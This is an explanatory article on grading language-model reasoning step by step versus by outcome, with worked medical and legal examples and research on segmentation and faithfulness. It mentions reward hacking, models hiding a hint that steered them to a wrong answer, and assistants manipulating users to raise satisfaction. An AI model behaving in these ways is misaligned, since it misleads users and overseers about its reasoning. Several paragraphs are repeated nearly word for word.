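# Grading reasoning step by step in medicine, law, research and agent tasks

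## Outcome grading and step grading

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, usually works through a hard question in writing before it answers. In *outcome grading*, the grader checks only whether the final answer or result is right, as in a multiple-choice exam. In *step grading*, which researchers also call process supervision or process feedback, the grader grades each intermediate step separately, like a teacher who gives marks for the working. The grader can be a human expert or another language model.

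Researchers developed both methods mainly on mathematics problems, and the best-known comparisons use such problems too. Diagnosing a patient, arguing a legal case, planning a study or completing a long computer task with an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) also takes many steps, but these fields have no formal rules for where a step begins or when it is correct. Whether step grading can work in them depends a good deal on how much its success in mathematics relied on features specific to mathematics.

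### Reward models and their uses

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict their grades. An *outcome reward model* is trained on labels for whole solutions and gives each response one score, while a *process reward model* is trained on labels for individual steps and scores each step.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an early outcome reward model, which they called a verifier. They collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, and had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem. A solution counted as correct if its final number matched the known answer. Labeling was easy because nobody had to read the reasoning, but solutions that reached the right number through flawed reasoning also went into the training data as correct.

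They then used the verifier for what researchers now call *best-of-N selection*, which means sampling N responses to a question, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. With N at 100, this improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Performance rose until N reached about 400 and then fell, probably because a very large pool contains some wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. A process reward model can also select responses this way if its step scores are combined into a single number, for instance by multiplying them.

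The other use is *reinforcement learning*. Here the model makes many complete attempts, or *rollouts*, each attempt earns a reward, and training adjusts the model so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the difference between the two kinds of grading as a difference in when the reward arrives. Let x be the question and y the full response. Training tries to maximise the expected total reward, which is

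- under outcome grading, E[R(x, y)], a single reward at the very end;
- under step grading, E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K], where R_k is a reward for the response up to the end of step k.

A single bad grade at the end of a long response does not show which step went wrong. This is called the credit assignment problem, and rewards at each step ease it. But to use the second formula, someone must already have decided where step k ends.

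Mistakes in a reward model also matter more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection, where a mistake results in one bad pick. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the reward model's scores thousands of times, so the model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Two experiments in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of outcome grading and step grading. The DeepMind study used GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters, and it measured two error rates. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

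The outcome-based model was trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based model was trained to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the answer.

| What the model learned from | What picked the answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
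| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The kind of feedback had little effect on final accuracy, but it did affect whether the reasoning was sound. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then reached the correct answer, 12, so outcome grading gives it full marks despite the garbled step.

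The last two rows of the table compare the reward models directly, and the gap between them is small. To train the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. Yet the outcome reward model, which was trained without step labels, agreed with them 85% of the time and agreed with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may hold only in mathematics. Final-answer error after reinforcement learning was also nearly the same, at 12.7% with the outcome reward model and 12.9% with the process reward model.

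Their trace error rates are noisy. The 19.8% rate drops to 7.9% if two annotators must both find an error, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. So people disagreed about what counts as a wrong step even in grade-school arithmetic.

The following year, step grading clearly outperformed outcome grading in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). This OpenAI study used GPT-4-based models and a much harder set of problems, MATH. The researchers hired people to label each step as positive, negative or neutral, and accepted only those who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The labellers mostly saw solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because labels on these were the most useful for improving it. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions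 to 12,000 problems.

Lightman and colleagues tested reward models on 500 problems kept out of training, with 1,860 sampled solutions for each. The process reward model picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On questions from recent school and competition exams, including physics and chemistry, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

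This comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, varying only the type of label, and step labels gave better results at every dataset size. They attributed the difference from the DeepMind result mainly to scale, since in their own data a small amount of step grading did about as well as a large amount of outcome grading. However, they showed this advantage only for best-of-N selection and did not use their reward models for reinforcement learning.

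Later comparisons are more mixed, and much of the field has since turned to grading outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning training rewarded correct final answers and a tidy format but did not grade steps. During that training, its accuracy on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they graded outcomes or steps, because of reward hacking.

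### What mathematics supplies

The labelling screen for PRM800K shows a short algebra problem: the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? In four lines, the solution runs:

1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
2. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 6x − 14.
4. So x = 14.

Each line contains one step, so the boundaries between steps are visible. A grader can check the lines one at a time, and needs to look only at line 2 to judge line 3. The problem has a fixed answer, which 14/35 = 2/5 confirms.

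Errors also carry forward. Suppose the writer forgets to double the 7 and puts 5x = 6x − 7 on line 3. Line 4 then becomes x = 7, which follows from line 3 but is wrong. This makes it natural to care only about the first mistake. Under the *first-error rule*, every step after the first wrong one counts as wrong, and Uesato and colleagues labelled their data this way. For most of their dataset, Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first negative step.

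To get clearly separated steps, Lightman and colleagues first had to train their model to write one step per line. They also needed a neutral label for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading, so grading the steps already required judgement.

In a doctor's note on a patient with sudden chest pain, one sentence can report a finding, draw an inference from it and order a test, so a reader could reasonably count it as one step or three. A grader also needs the rest of the chart and some clinical experience to judge a statement like "A clot in the lung is unlikely", which may be reasonable given the evidence available that morning and still turn out to be false. A wrong early guess doesn't always lead to a wrong final diagnosis, since the next test may correct it. Diagnosis often still has a fixed answer, which a scan, a biopsy or the course of the illness may reveal, though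 this can take weeks and sometimes never happens.

A legal opinion can lack all four properties. Its paragraphs mix facts, rules and judgement. Whether a precedent applies is often the point in dispute, so a grader can't verify that step from the previous line alone. Lawyers commonly argue several separate grounds, and the others can still hold if one fails. Most disputes never reach a court ruling, so there may be no answer to check against, and when a court does rule, judges on the same panel may disagree.

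*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the reasons behind DeepSeek's choices, says the team dropped process reward models partly because general reasoning is hard to divide into small steps and because it is hard to tell whether any one step is right. For agents, developers have to estimate whether a single action was correct from how the task turns out, according to the review of earlier work in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on models that reason over retrieved documents, reports that research on process reward models was still concentrated on formal reasoning in September 2026.

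### The safety case for step grading

One reason to grade steps outside mathematics, largely separate from test scores, is that some outcomes can't be used for training. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, made this argument in an April 2022 post, *Supervise process, not outcomes*. They restated it with co-workers in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023), using long-range forecasting, and the policy decisions that rest on it, as their example. The outcome that would show whether a forecast was good arrives too late to train on. Developers would have to reward something else, such as whether evaluators like the forecast, and they may then get forecasts that seem careful and methodical but have got worse in ways that are hard to measure. They can grade the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind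 a forecast as soon as it is made. The same applies wherever outcomes are hard to obtain or impossible to check.

Step grading also rewards reasoning that people endorse. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction, by contrast, can gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues point out that if people grade each action on its merits, a later change in the users brings that action no extra reward. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* adds that human experts would still understand what the system does, because it would have to justify each step to them, and that they would give bad grades to steps towards deception or hoarding resources. Safer methods often reduce performance, but step grading improved it in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) says it is unknown how far this result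 extends to other domains.

Step grading requires graders who can recognize a good step, and sometimes nobody can. Engineers can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power consumption and area, but grading its moves would take detailed knowledge of chip design. A grader may also judge a step by the outcome it seems likely to produce, which brings outcomes back into step grading. And the written steps may not be the computation that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues raise all three points. But they also expect outcome and step feedback to agree more in mathematics than elsewhere, because bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, while manipulating a user may well raise reported satisfaction. If they are right, their results understate what step grading could add in other fields.

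There was little direct evidence from such fields at the time. Ought split real research questions into subtasks, had a developer inspect the output of each, and repaired the ones that failed. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. However, the developer always had the correct answer, so this did not test the situation for which Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted step grading.

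### Agreement beyond chance

When there is no answer key, the usual check on a step grade is whether a second competent grader gives the same one. The percentage of matching grades can mislead because graders can agree by chance. About 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, and two people who marked steps "correct" at random at that rate would still agree about 61% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* removes this share of luck for two graders:

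kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would be expected to agree if each gave the same share of each rating but graded independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Suppose two doctors each grade the same 100 steps, each calls 90 of them correct, and they agree on 84. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each had called only half the steps correct, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68.

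*Krippendorff's alpha* serves the same purpose for any number of graders, and it works even when some graders skipped items. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also be used for ratings on a scale, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

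## What counts as a step when there are no formal rules

*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics in which splitting the text at blank lines separates "for the second term, we have" from the equation it introduces, so neither piece is a complete thought. The paper instead defines a step as a passage that serves one purpose, holds together logically and ends when the reasoning enters a new phase. This definition fits the reasoning better but requires more judgment from the reader. For example, Sentence 4 reports a result and draws a conclusion from it, and readers could disagree about whether that is one purpose or two.

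Professional stages have a similar weakness. Doctors know what the stages are, but sentence 4 belongs to two of them. Lawyers have a standard sequence of issue, rule, application and conclusion, but *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that it has no separate place for the facts. Grading by criteria doesn't require dividing the text, although experts first have to agree on the list. Actions usually have clear boundaries. An order for a blood test, for example, is a separate event in the hospital's records.

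Actions are the hardest to judge without knowing the outcome. Sending the man home looks harmless if he sleeps well and reckless if he collapses in the car park, yet the doctor had the same information in both cases. The inference in sentence 4 is easier to judge because it is bad even if the man really does have reflux. A list of criteria can also avoid depending on the outcome, but only if its writers stick to what the doctor could have known. Someone who has seen the final diagnosis may demand a test that few doctors would have ordered at the time.

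Criteria do badly on the last test when a grader applies them partway through the text. The criterion "Repeats the troponin test" is unmet at sentence 4, but the doctor could still meet it in sentence 6. How well inferences do depends on what the grade is meant to measure.

Grading the steps of a diagnosis or a legal argument requires first deciding what a step is. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) call this non-trivial even in their work, which is mainly on mathematics, because definitions vary with the model, the problem and the aim of the research. Medical educators also have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning, let alone of its parts, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*.

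There are five main candidates for the unit:

- a stretch of text, such as a sentence or a paragraph;
- an inference from premises to a conclusion;
- a stage that the profession recognises, such as taking a patient's history;
- an issue or criterion that good work has to cover;
- a decision or action, such as ordering a test.

### One case, five divisions

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department writes this invented note:

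1. A 58-year-old man has had burning chest pain for an hour, since a large dinner.
2. This could be acid reflux or a heart attack.
3. His ECG is normal.
4. His troponin is normal too, so he has not had a heart attack.
5. He has acid reflux and can go home with an antacid.

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Troponin can take a few hours to rise, so a normal result one hour after the pain began does not rule out a heart attack. The doctor should have repeated the test before deciding.

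| Unit | Pieces of the note | Where the mistake falls |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of text | Five sentences | Sentence 4, which also reports a test result correctly |
| Inference | From the symptoms to two possible causes; from the tests to "no heart attack"; from that and the dinner to reflux; from reflux to going home | The inference from the tests to "no heart attack" |
| Professional stage | History, possible causes, tests, diagnosis, treatment | Tests, if the fault was stopping too early; diagnosis, if the fault was misreading the result |
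| Issue or criterion | Considers a heart attack; does an ECG; measures troponin; repeats the troponin test | "Repeats the troponin test", which matches nothing in the note |
| Decision or action | Order an ECG; order a troponin test; send the man home | Sending the man home |

The choice of unit also changes the score and the feedback the doctor gets. The note scores 60% by sentence under the first-error rule (three of five correct), 67% by action (two of three correct) and 75% by criterion (three of four met). Someone grading inferences would explain that the blood test came too early to be conclusive, while someone grading actions might say only that the man should have stayed.

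### Data, warrants and claims

An inference is the closest of the five units to a line of algebra. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument*, divided it into three parts. The *claim* is the conclusion, the *data* are the facts someone offers to support it, and the *warrant* is a general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim. In one of his examples, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the data are that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. A critic can ask for the data ("What have you got to go on?") or for the warrant ("How do you get there?").

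People usually state their data but not their warrant. The data in sentence 4 are true, and the mistake lies in a warrant that the doctor never wrote down. A grader therefore has to supply the warrant, and two graders may supply different ones. One might supply "A normal troponin result rules out a heart attack", which is false for a test this early. Another might supply "A normal ECG and a normal troponin result together make a heart attack less likely", which is much easier to defend but supports only a weaker claim. Because many warrants support only a weaker claim, Toulmin added qualifiers such as "probably", and conditions of exception, to his scheme. "He has probably not had a heart attack" would have been a better conclusion, but it still wouldn't have justified sending the man home.

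Toulmin also argued that the data people cite depend on the warrants they accept in their field. Anyone who knows the rules of algebra can check a line of algebra, but a grader checking sentence 4 has to know how fast troponin rises. In law the warrant is often a legal rule, and the parties may disagree about which rule applies.

### Three tests for a unit

A step should be defined so that different readers find the same boundaries. A grader should be able to judge it without knowing how the case ended, since otherwise step grading becomes outcome grading. Its grade should also stay the same when the writer adds later steps.

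Sentences and line breaks give the clearest boundaries, because a program can find them, but they often separate things that belong together. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics in which blank lines split the words "for the second term, we have" from the equation they introduce, so neither piece is a complete thought. The paper instead defines a step as a passage that serves one purpose, holds together logically and ends when the reasoning enters a new phase. This definition fits the reasoning better but requires more judgment from the reader. For example, sentence 4 reports a result and draws a conclusion from it, and readers could disagree about whether that is one purpose or two.

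Professional stages have a similar weakness. Doctors know what the stages are, but sentence 4 belongs to two of them. Lawyers have a standard sequence of issue, rule, application and conclusion, and Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that it has no separate place for the facts. Criteria need no boundaries in the text, but experts first have to agree on the list. Actions usually have clear boundaries. For example, an order for a blood test is a separate event in the hospital's records.

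Actions are the hardest to judge without knowing the outcome. Sending the man home looks harmless if he sleeps well and reckless if he collapses in the car park, yet the doctor had the same information in both cases. The inference in sentence 4 is easier to judge because it is bad even if the man does have reflux. A list of criteria can also be applied without knowing the outcome, but only if its writers stick to what the doctor could have known. Someone who has already seen the final diagnosis may require a test that few doctors would have ordered at the time.

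Criteria do badly on the last test if a grader applies them midway. The doctor hasn't met "Repeats the troponin test" at sentence 4, but could still meet it in a sixth sentence. For inferences, the result depends on what the grade measures.

### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

In a deductive argument, extra premises never invalidate a conclusion. If 5x = 6x − 14, then x = 14, whatever else anyone learns. Doctors and lawyers mostly rely on *defeasible* reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but it can be false even when they are all true, and new information can remove that support.

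The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways this happens. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. If a second troponin test comes back high, the doctor has a reason to think the man did have a heart attack. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. If the laboratory reports that it may have mixed up two patients' samples, the doctor has no new evidence of a heart attack but can no longer treat the normal result as evidence against one.

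The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about law in 1949. Even when an agreement satisfies the standard definition of a contract, special circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists. Judges also have to rule on the facts that the two parties present, which are incomplete.

A grader of defeasible reasoning therefore has to assess separately whether a step was reasonable given what the writer knew at the time and whether its conclusion turned out to be true. Only the first assessment stays fixed as the case develops. It requires knowing what information was available at each point, which a finished summary may not show. In patient records, a later entry can also legitimately replace an earlier one, and Jiang and colleagues found no existing test of whether a model recognises when this has happened.

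Graders need to take particular care with hypotheses. In sentence 2 the doctor raises a possible heart attack. If repeated tests later exclude it, the doctor was still right to raise it. A grader who knows the answer was reflux and looks for the first wrong statement could mistake this good practice for an error. Language models often raise and drop hypotheses in this way, because developers now train them to produce long reasoning that hesitates and backtracks. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, warn that existing grading methods give low scores to a wrong step even if the model later corrects it. A model trained on such grades could learn to commit to an answer too early. A fairer test is whether the hypothesis was worth raising and whether the evidence justified dropping it.

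### How doctors reach a diagnosis

Research on clinical thinking describes two main ways doctors reach a diagnosis. They can generate a few hypotheses early and test them with questions and examinations that would tell them apart, or they can recognise a pattern. An experienced doctor who sees a painful band of blisters on one side of a patient's chest may think of shingles without first working through alternatives. Doctors combine the two methods, and a pattern often suggests the hypothesis they then test.

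A doctor who tests hypotheses takes several steps that a grader can check, but a doctor who recognizes a condition may take only one. If a grader asks the doctor to explain the shingles diagnosis, the doctor can point to the blisters, but may have come up with that explanation afterwards. A grader who insists on a list of alternatives would mark down a quick and correct diagnosis. Recognition can also lead to a wrong diagnosis without an obviously bad step. Burning pain after a large dinner fits the pattern of reflux, and a doctor who sees that pattern may give other evidence too little attention. A grader can still check whether the doctor looked for findings that did not fit reflux.

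The Script Concordance Test, an exam from medical education, uses a different kind of step, a change in belief. The candidate is given a hypothesis and a new finding, and rates how much more or less plausible the finding makes the hypothesis, on a scale from −2 to +2. The score depends on how a panel of experts answered. The plausibility of a hypothesis can therefore rise and fall without anyone having made an error. Jiang and colleagues report that McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten language models. The models did substantially worse than on multiple-choice exams, choosing the extreme ratings too often and the neutral one too rarely.

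Knowing when to stop is part of reasoning too. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. On this view, the doctor in the chest-pain case stopped searching too soon, and a grader who marks only the steps the doctor took can miss this. Rao and colleagues, whose study Jiang and colleagues also describe, tested 21 language models on 29 standardised cases and found that the models, too, often settled on one diagnosis while others were still plausible. The models did well at the final diagnosis and worst at the early stages, so grading only the outcome would hide much of this problem.

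### Missing steps, joint judgements and separate routes

The doctor never mentions a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, which is a rarer but often deadly cause of chest pain. Whether the doctor dismissed the possibility or never thought of it, there is no text to grade, so a grader will notice the gap only by comparing the note with an idea of what it should contain. Models often leave such gaps. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which Ismail and colleagues graded models on five difficult clinical scenarios, using 184 criteria that clinicians had written and weighted by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the most safety-critical ones.

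Every writer leaves out obvious steps, and a grader who penalised this would reward padding. Lee and Hockenmaier found no consensus on how much a model may omit. One research team labelled the statement "A part of something is present in that something" a necessary step, and another labelled it unnecessary.

Some judgements depend on many considerations at once. To decide whether the man can go home, a doctor might consider his age, the kind of pain, the test results and whether he lives alone. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that the force of one consideration depends on the others and can even reverse. The pleasure an act gives normally counts in its favour, but it counts against the act if it comes from watching others suffer. Similarly, a normal blood pressure is usually reassuring, but it can be a warning sign in a patient whose pressure is typically very high. Adding up separate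 grades for each consideration can therefore give the wrong result, so the grader may have to treat the whole judgement as one step.

Two sound arguments may also have no steps in common. One lawyer may defend a client by arguing that the parties never formed a contract, and another by arguing that the other side sued too late. A grader who compares the second defence with a model answer based on the first will find every expected step missing. Treatment decisions raise the same problem because doctors can often defend more than one plan. A list of criteria can allow for this if it includes only what every good answer needs.

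### Four qualities of a step

Two graders can agree on where a step begins and ends and still grade it differently because they apply different criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria researchers use into four qualities.

*Groundedness* means the step is true to the question and any evidence supplied. "His ECG is normal" would fail if the recording showed an abnormality. *Validity* means the step contains no errors. Researchers often check whether it follows from the earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them. Sentence 4 fails because its conclusion does not follow. *Coherence* means the earlier steps have supplied what this one needs. If the doctor wrote "because of his allergy, avoid aspirin" without first mentioning an allergy, the step would be incoherent even if the man had one. *Utility* means the step helps to reach the correct answer. Researchers measure it by comparing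 the step with a known solution or by estimating the chance of reaching a correct answer from there.

Groundedness is narrower than factual truth. It covers claims about the patient's chart but not general medical knowledge, such as how fast troponin rises. In Toulmin's terms, groundedness concerns the data, and a medical grader also has to check whether the warrants are true.

A step can have one quality and lack another. If the man does have reflux, sentence 4 is invalid but useful, because it leads to the right diagnosis. Such cases are common in difficult mathematics. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a study that found invalid reasoning behind up to 51.8% of correct answers on a set of olympiad-level problems.

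A reward model trained to detect one quality may be poor at detecting another. In a comparison of process reward models built on the same base model, those trained on utility labels were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on validity labels. Utility labels are attractive because developers can produce them automatically from the final answer, but in medicine or law, using them would reward a bad inference that happened to lead to the right result.

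### Displayed reasoning and the computation behind it

A grader sees only the reasoning a model displays, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call displayed reasoning *faithful* if it accurately reflects that computation. Faithfulness is separate from validity, since a model can write a flawless argument for an answer it reached in some other way. To test faithfulness, researchers usually change something and see whether the answer changes.

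In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. After a model had answered and explained its answer, they blanked out the material behind one stated step at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, though the others may still have mattered, because the remaining text could have contained the same information. In another experiment they added a hint that named a wrong option, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases.

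In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in exam questions. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one small model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across 11 models with visible reasoning, most of them small, the reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. The unchanged answers are weak evidence on their own, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of a sample of edited questions. It is more worrying that the reasoning so often left out the new detail.

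Written steps seem to matter more when the problem is hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into a small model's correct reasoning and made the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The arithmetic errors were of a different kind, but the effect of difficulty remained when Jia and Mu used the same kind throughout. On easy problems the model could apparently find the answer without its written steps. This may help explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations for correct answers to medical exam questions were often less faithful than those for incorrect answers.

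Models can also correct a mistake internally while leaving it in the text, according to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026). A grader applying the first-error rule would then mark every later step wrong, even though the model had not relied on the mistake.

Nor can graders easily tell from the text which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step contributed to small models' answers to mathematics problems. They had the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and calculated

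contribution of a step = chance of reaching the original answer after the step − chance before it.

In two similar-looking steps of one solution, the model wondered whether it had made an error. One step left the model's chance of success unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that graded the steps from the text alone found the important ones more often than random guessing would, but did far worse than the precision of the measurements would have allowed. A logically necessary step can add little or nothing to the chance of success if the model would almost certainly have worked out the same thing anyway.

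One study points the other way. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models' diagnoses and explanations with those of an expert panel. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, diagnosis and reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.85, and the paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. But a model that reached the right diagnosis by pattern-matching could also write a good justification afterwards, which would produce the same correlation.

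The experiments that altered questions or reasoning mostly used small models, and the larger models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for current models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others. Jiang and colleagues recommend grading a model's expressed reasoning and testing its faithfulness in separate experiments. Expressed reasoning is worth grading even if it is unfaithful, because a doctor who reads that a normal troponin result rules out a heart attack may send the patient home.

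## Cutting a text into steps

Researchers call the division of a text into steps *segmentation*, and they call the size of the steps *granularity*. They developed most segmentation methods on mathematics, so it helps to try them on a medical text. Suppose a doctor writes this invented note:

1. A 45-year-old woman has had a painful, swollen left calf for two days.
2. She took a long flight last week.
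3. She has not injured the leg.
4. The calf is tender and 4 cm wider than the right one.
5. The most likely cause is a blood clot in a deep vein.
6. A torn muscle is possible but less likely.
7. Her D-dimer is normal.
8. So she does not have a clot.
9. However, an ultrasound shows a clot behind the knee.
10. She has a deep vein thrombosis.
11. Nothing in her history makes bleeding likely.
12. She should start a blood thinner today.

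D-dimer is a protein fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. A normal level makes a clot unlikely only if the patient's risk was low to begin with, and this woman's was not. Sentence 8 is therefore wrong. It is the only mistake, and no later sentence depends on it.

### Layout, length and transition words

The most common method is to split the text at blank lines. A program can do this using only the text, and it takes almost no work because language models usually put a blank line between one idea and the next anyway.

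This can produce a very large number of fragments. Belkhiter and colleagues split the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model this way. The reasoning averaged 14 steps per problem on GSM8K and 469 on AIME competition problems, where steps were only about 28 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Outside mathematics, it averaged 187 steps per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 65 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

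Splitting at blank lines also makes the number of steps depend on layout. The program finds one step if the doctor writes the note as one paragraph and twelve if she leaves a blank line after every sentence, although her reasoning is the same.

Splitting at the ends of sentences gives twelve steps in either case. But a simple program may mistake the full stop in an abbreviation or a decimal number for the end of a sentence, and clinical notes and legal citations are full of both. A sentence may also be too small to judge on its own. For example, a grader can't tell whether "So she does not have a clot" follows without reading sentence 7.

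A third option is to give every step roughly the same number of tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, while training models to reason more briefly. They allowed about 350 tokens per step, moved each cut to the next line break, and made the steps longer if there would otherwise be more than 25. This limits the number of steps, but a cut can fall in the middle of an argument. The doctor's note has far fewer than 350 tokens, so it would be a single step.

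Even mechanically cut steps can be informative. Li and colleagues scored each step by how far it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer above its previous peak. They then deleted single steps from correct solutions and had the model continue. Accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points when they deleted a high-scoring step and by 1.3 points when they deleted a low-scoring one.

Cutting a text at transition words follows the reasoning more closely. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, noticed that words such as "however", "thus", "so", "but" and "wait" often appear where a model moves from one step to the next. Their program skips the opening, where the model restates the problem, then searches for these words. It cuts at the start of each sentence that contains one and keeps a minimum distance between cuts. They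 preferred fixed rules to a second language model because a second model would add its own uncertainty.

In the doctor's note, "but", "so" and "however" would produce cuts before sentences 6, 8 and 9, if the minimum distance allowed them. These cuts would isolate the incorrect sentence, but also separate it from the test result it relies on. If the doctor had left these words out, there would be no cuts.

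Li and colleagues compared all four methods by training the same small model with each. They tested each version on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and on the 2025 AIME.

| Where the cuts fall | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length in tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of sentences | 79.3% | 1,319 | 21.3% | 4,128 |
| Line breaks | 84.4% | 1,450 | 22.5% | 4,307 |
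| Transition words | 85.7% | 1,788 | 23.3% | 5,306 |
| About every 350 tokens | 86.5% | 1,597 | 23.3% | 4,627 |

Splitting the text into sentences gave clearly the worst results on MATH-500. The AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of one or two points there mean little. Li and colleagues think that small fragments make it harder to estimate a step's importance. The training may also have exaggerated the effect, because it penalised steps that added little, and a single sentence often adds little. The models trained with text split at sentences or line breaks wrote the shortest answers, and they may have lost some accuracy by cutting useful reasoning. Varying the token budget showed that steps can also be too large, since one score then covers too much text. A budget of about 350 tokens worked best.

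### Tags that the model writes

Developers can also tell a model to mark its own steps as it writes. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instruct the model to put numbered tags around each step, and a program then uses the tags to extract the steps. The boundaries can follow the meaning of the text without a second model. However, Belkhiter and colleagues consider this approach unreliable, because models have not been trained on the task and can make mistakes. The tags also add to the text the model has to produce.

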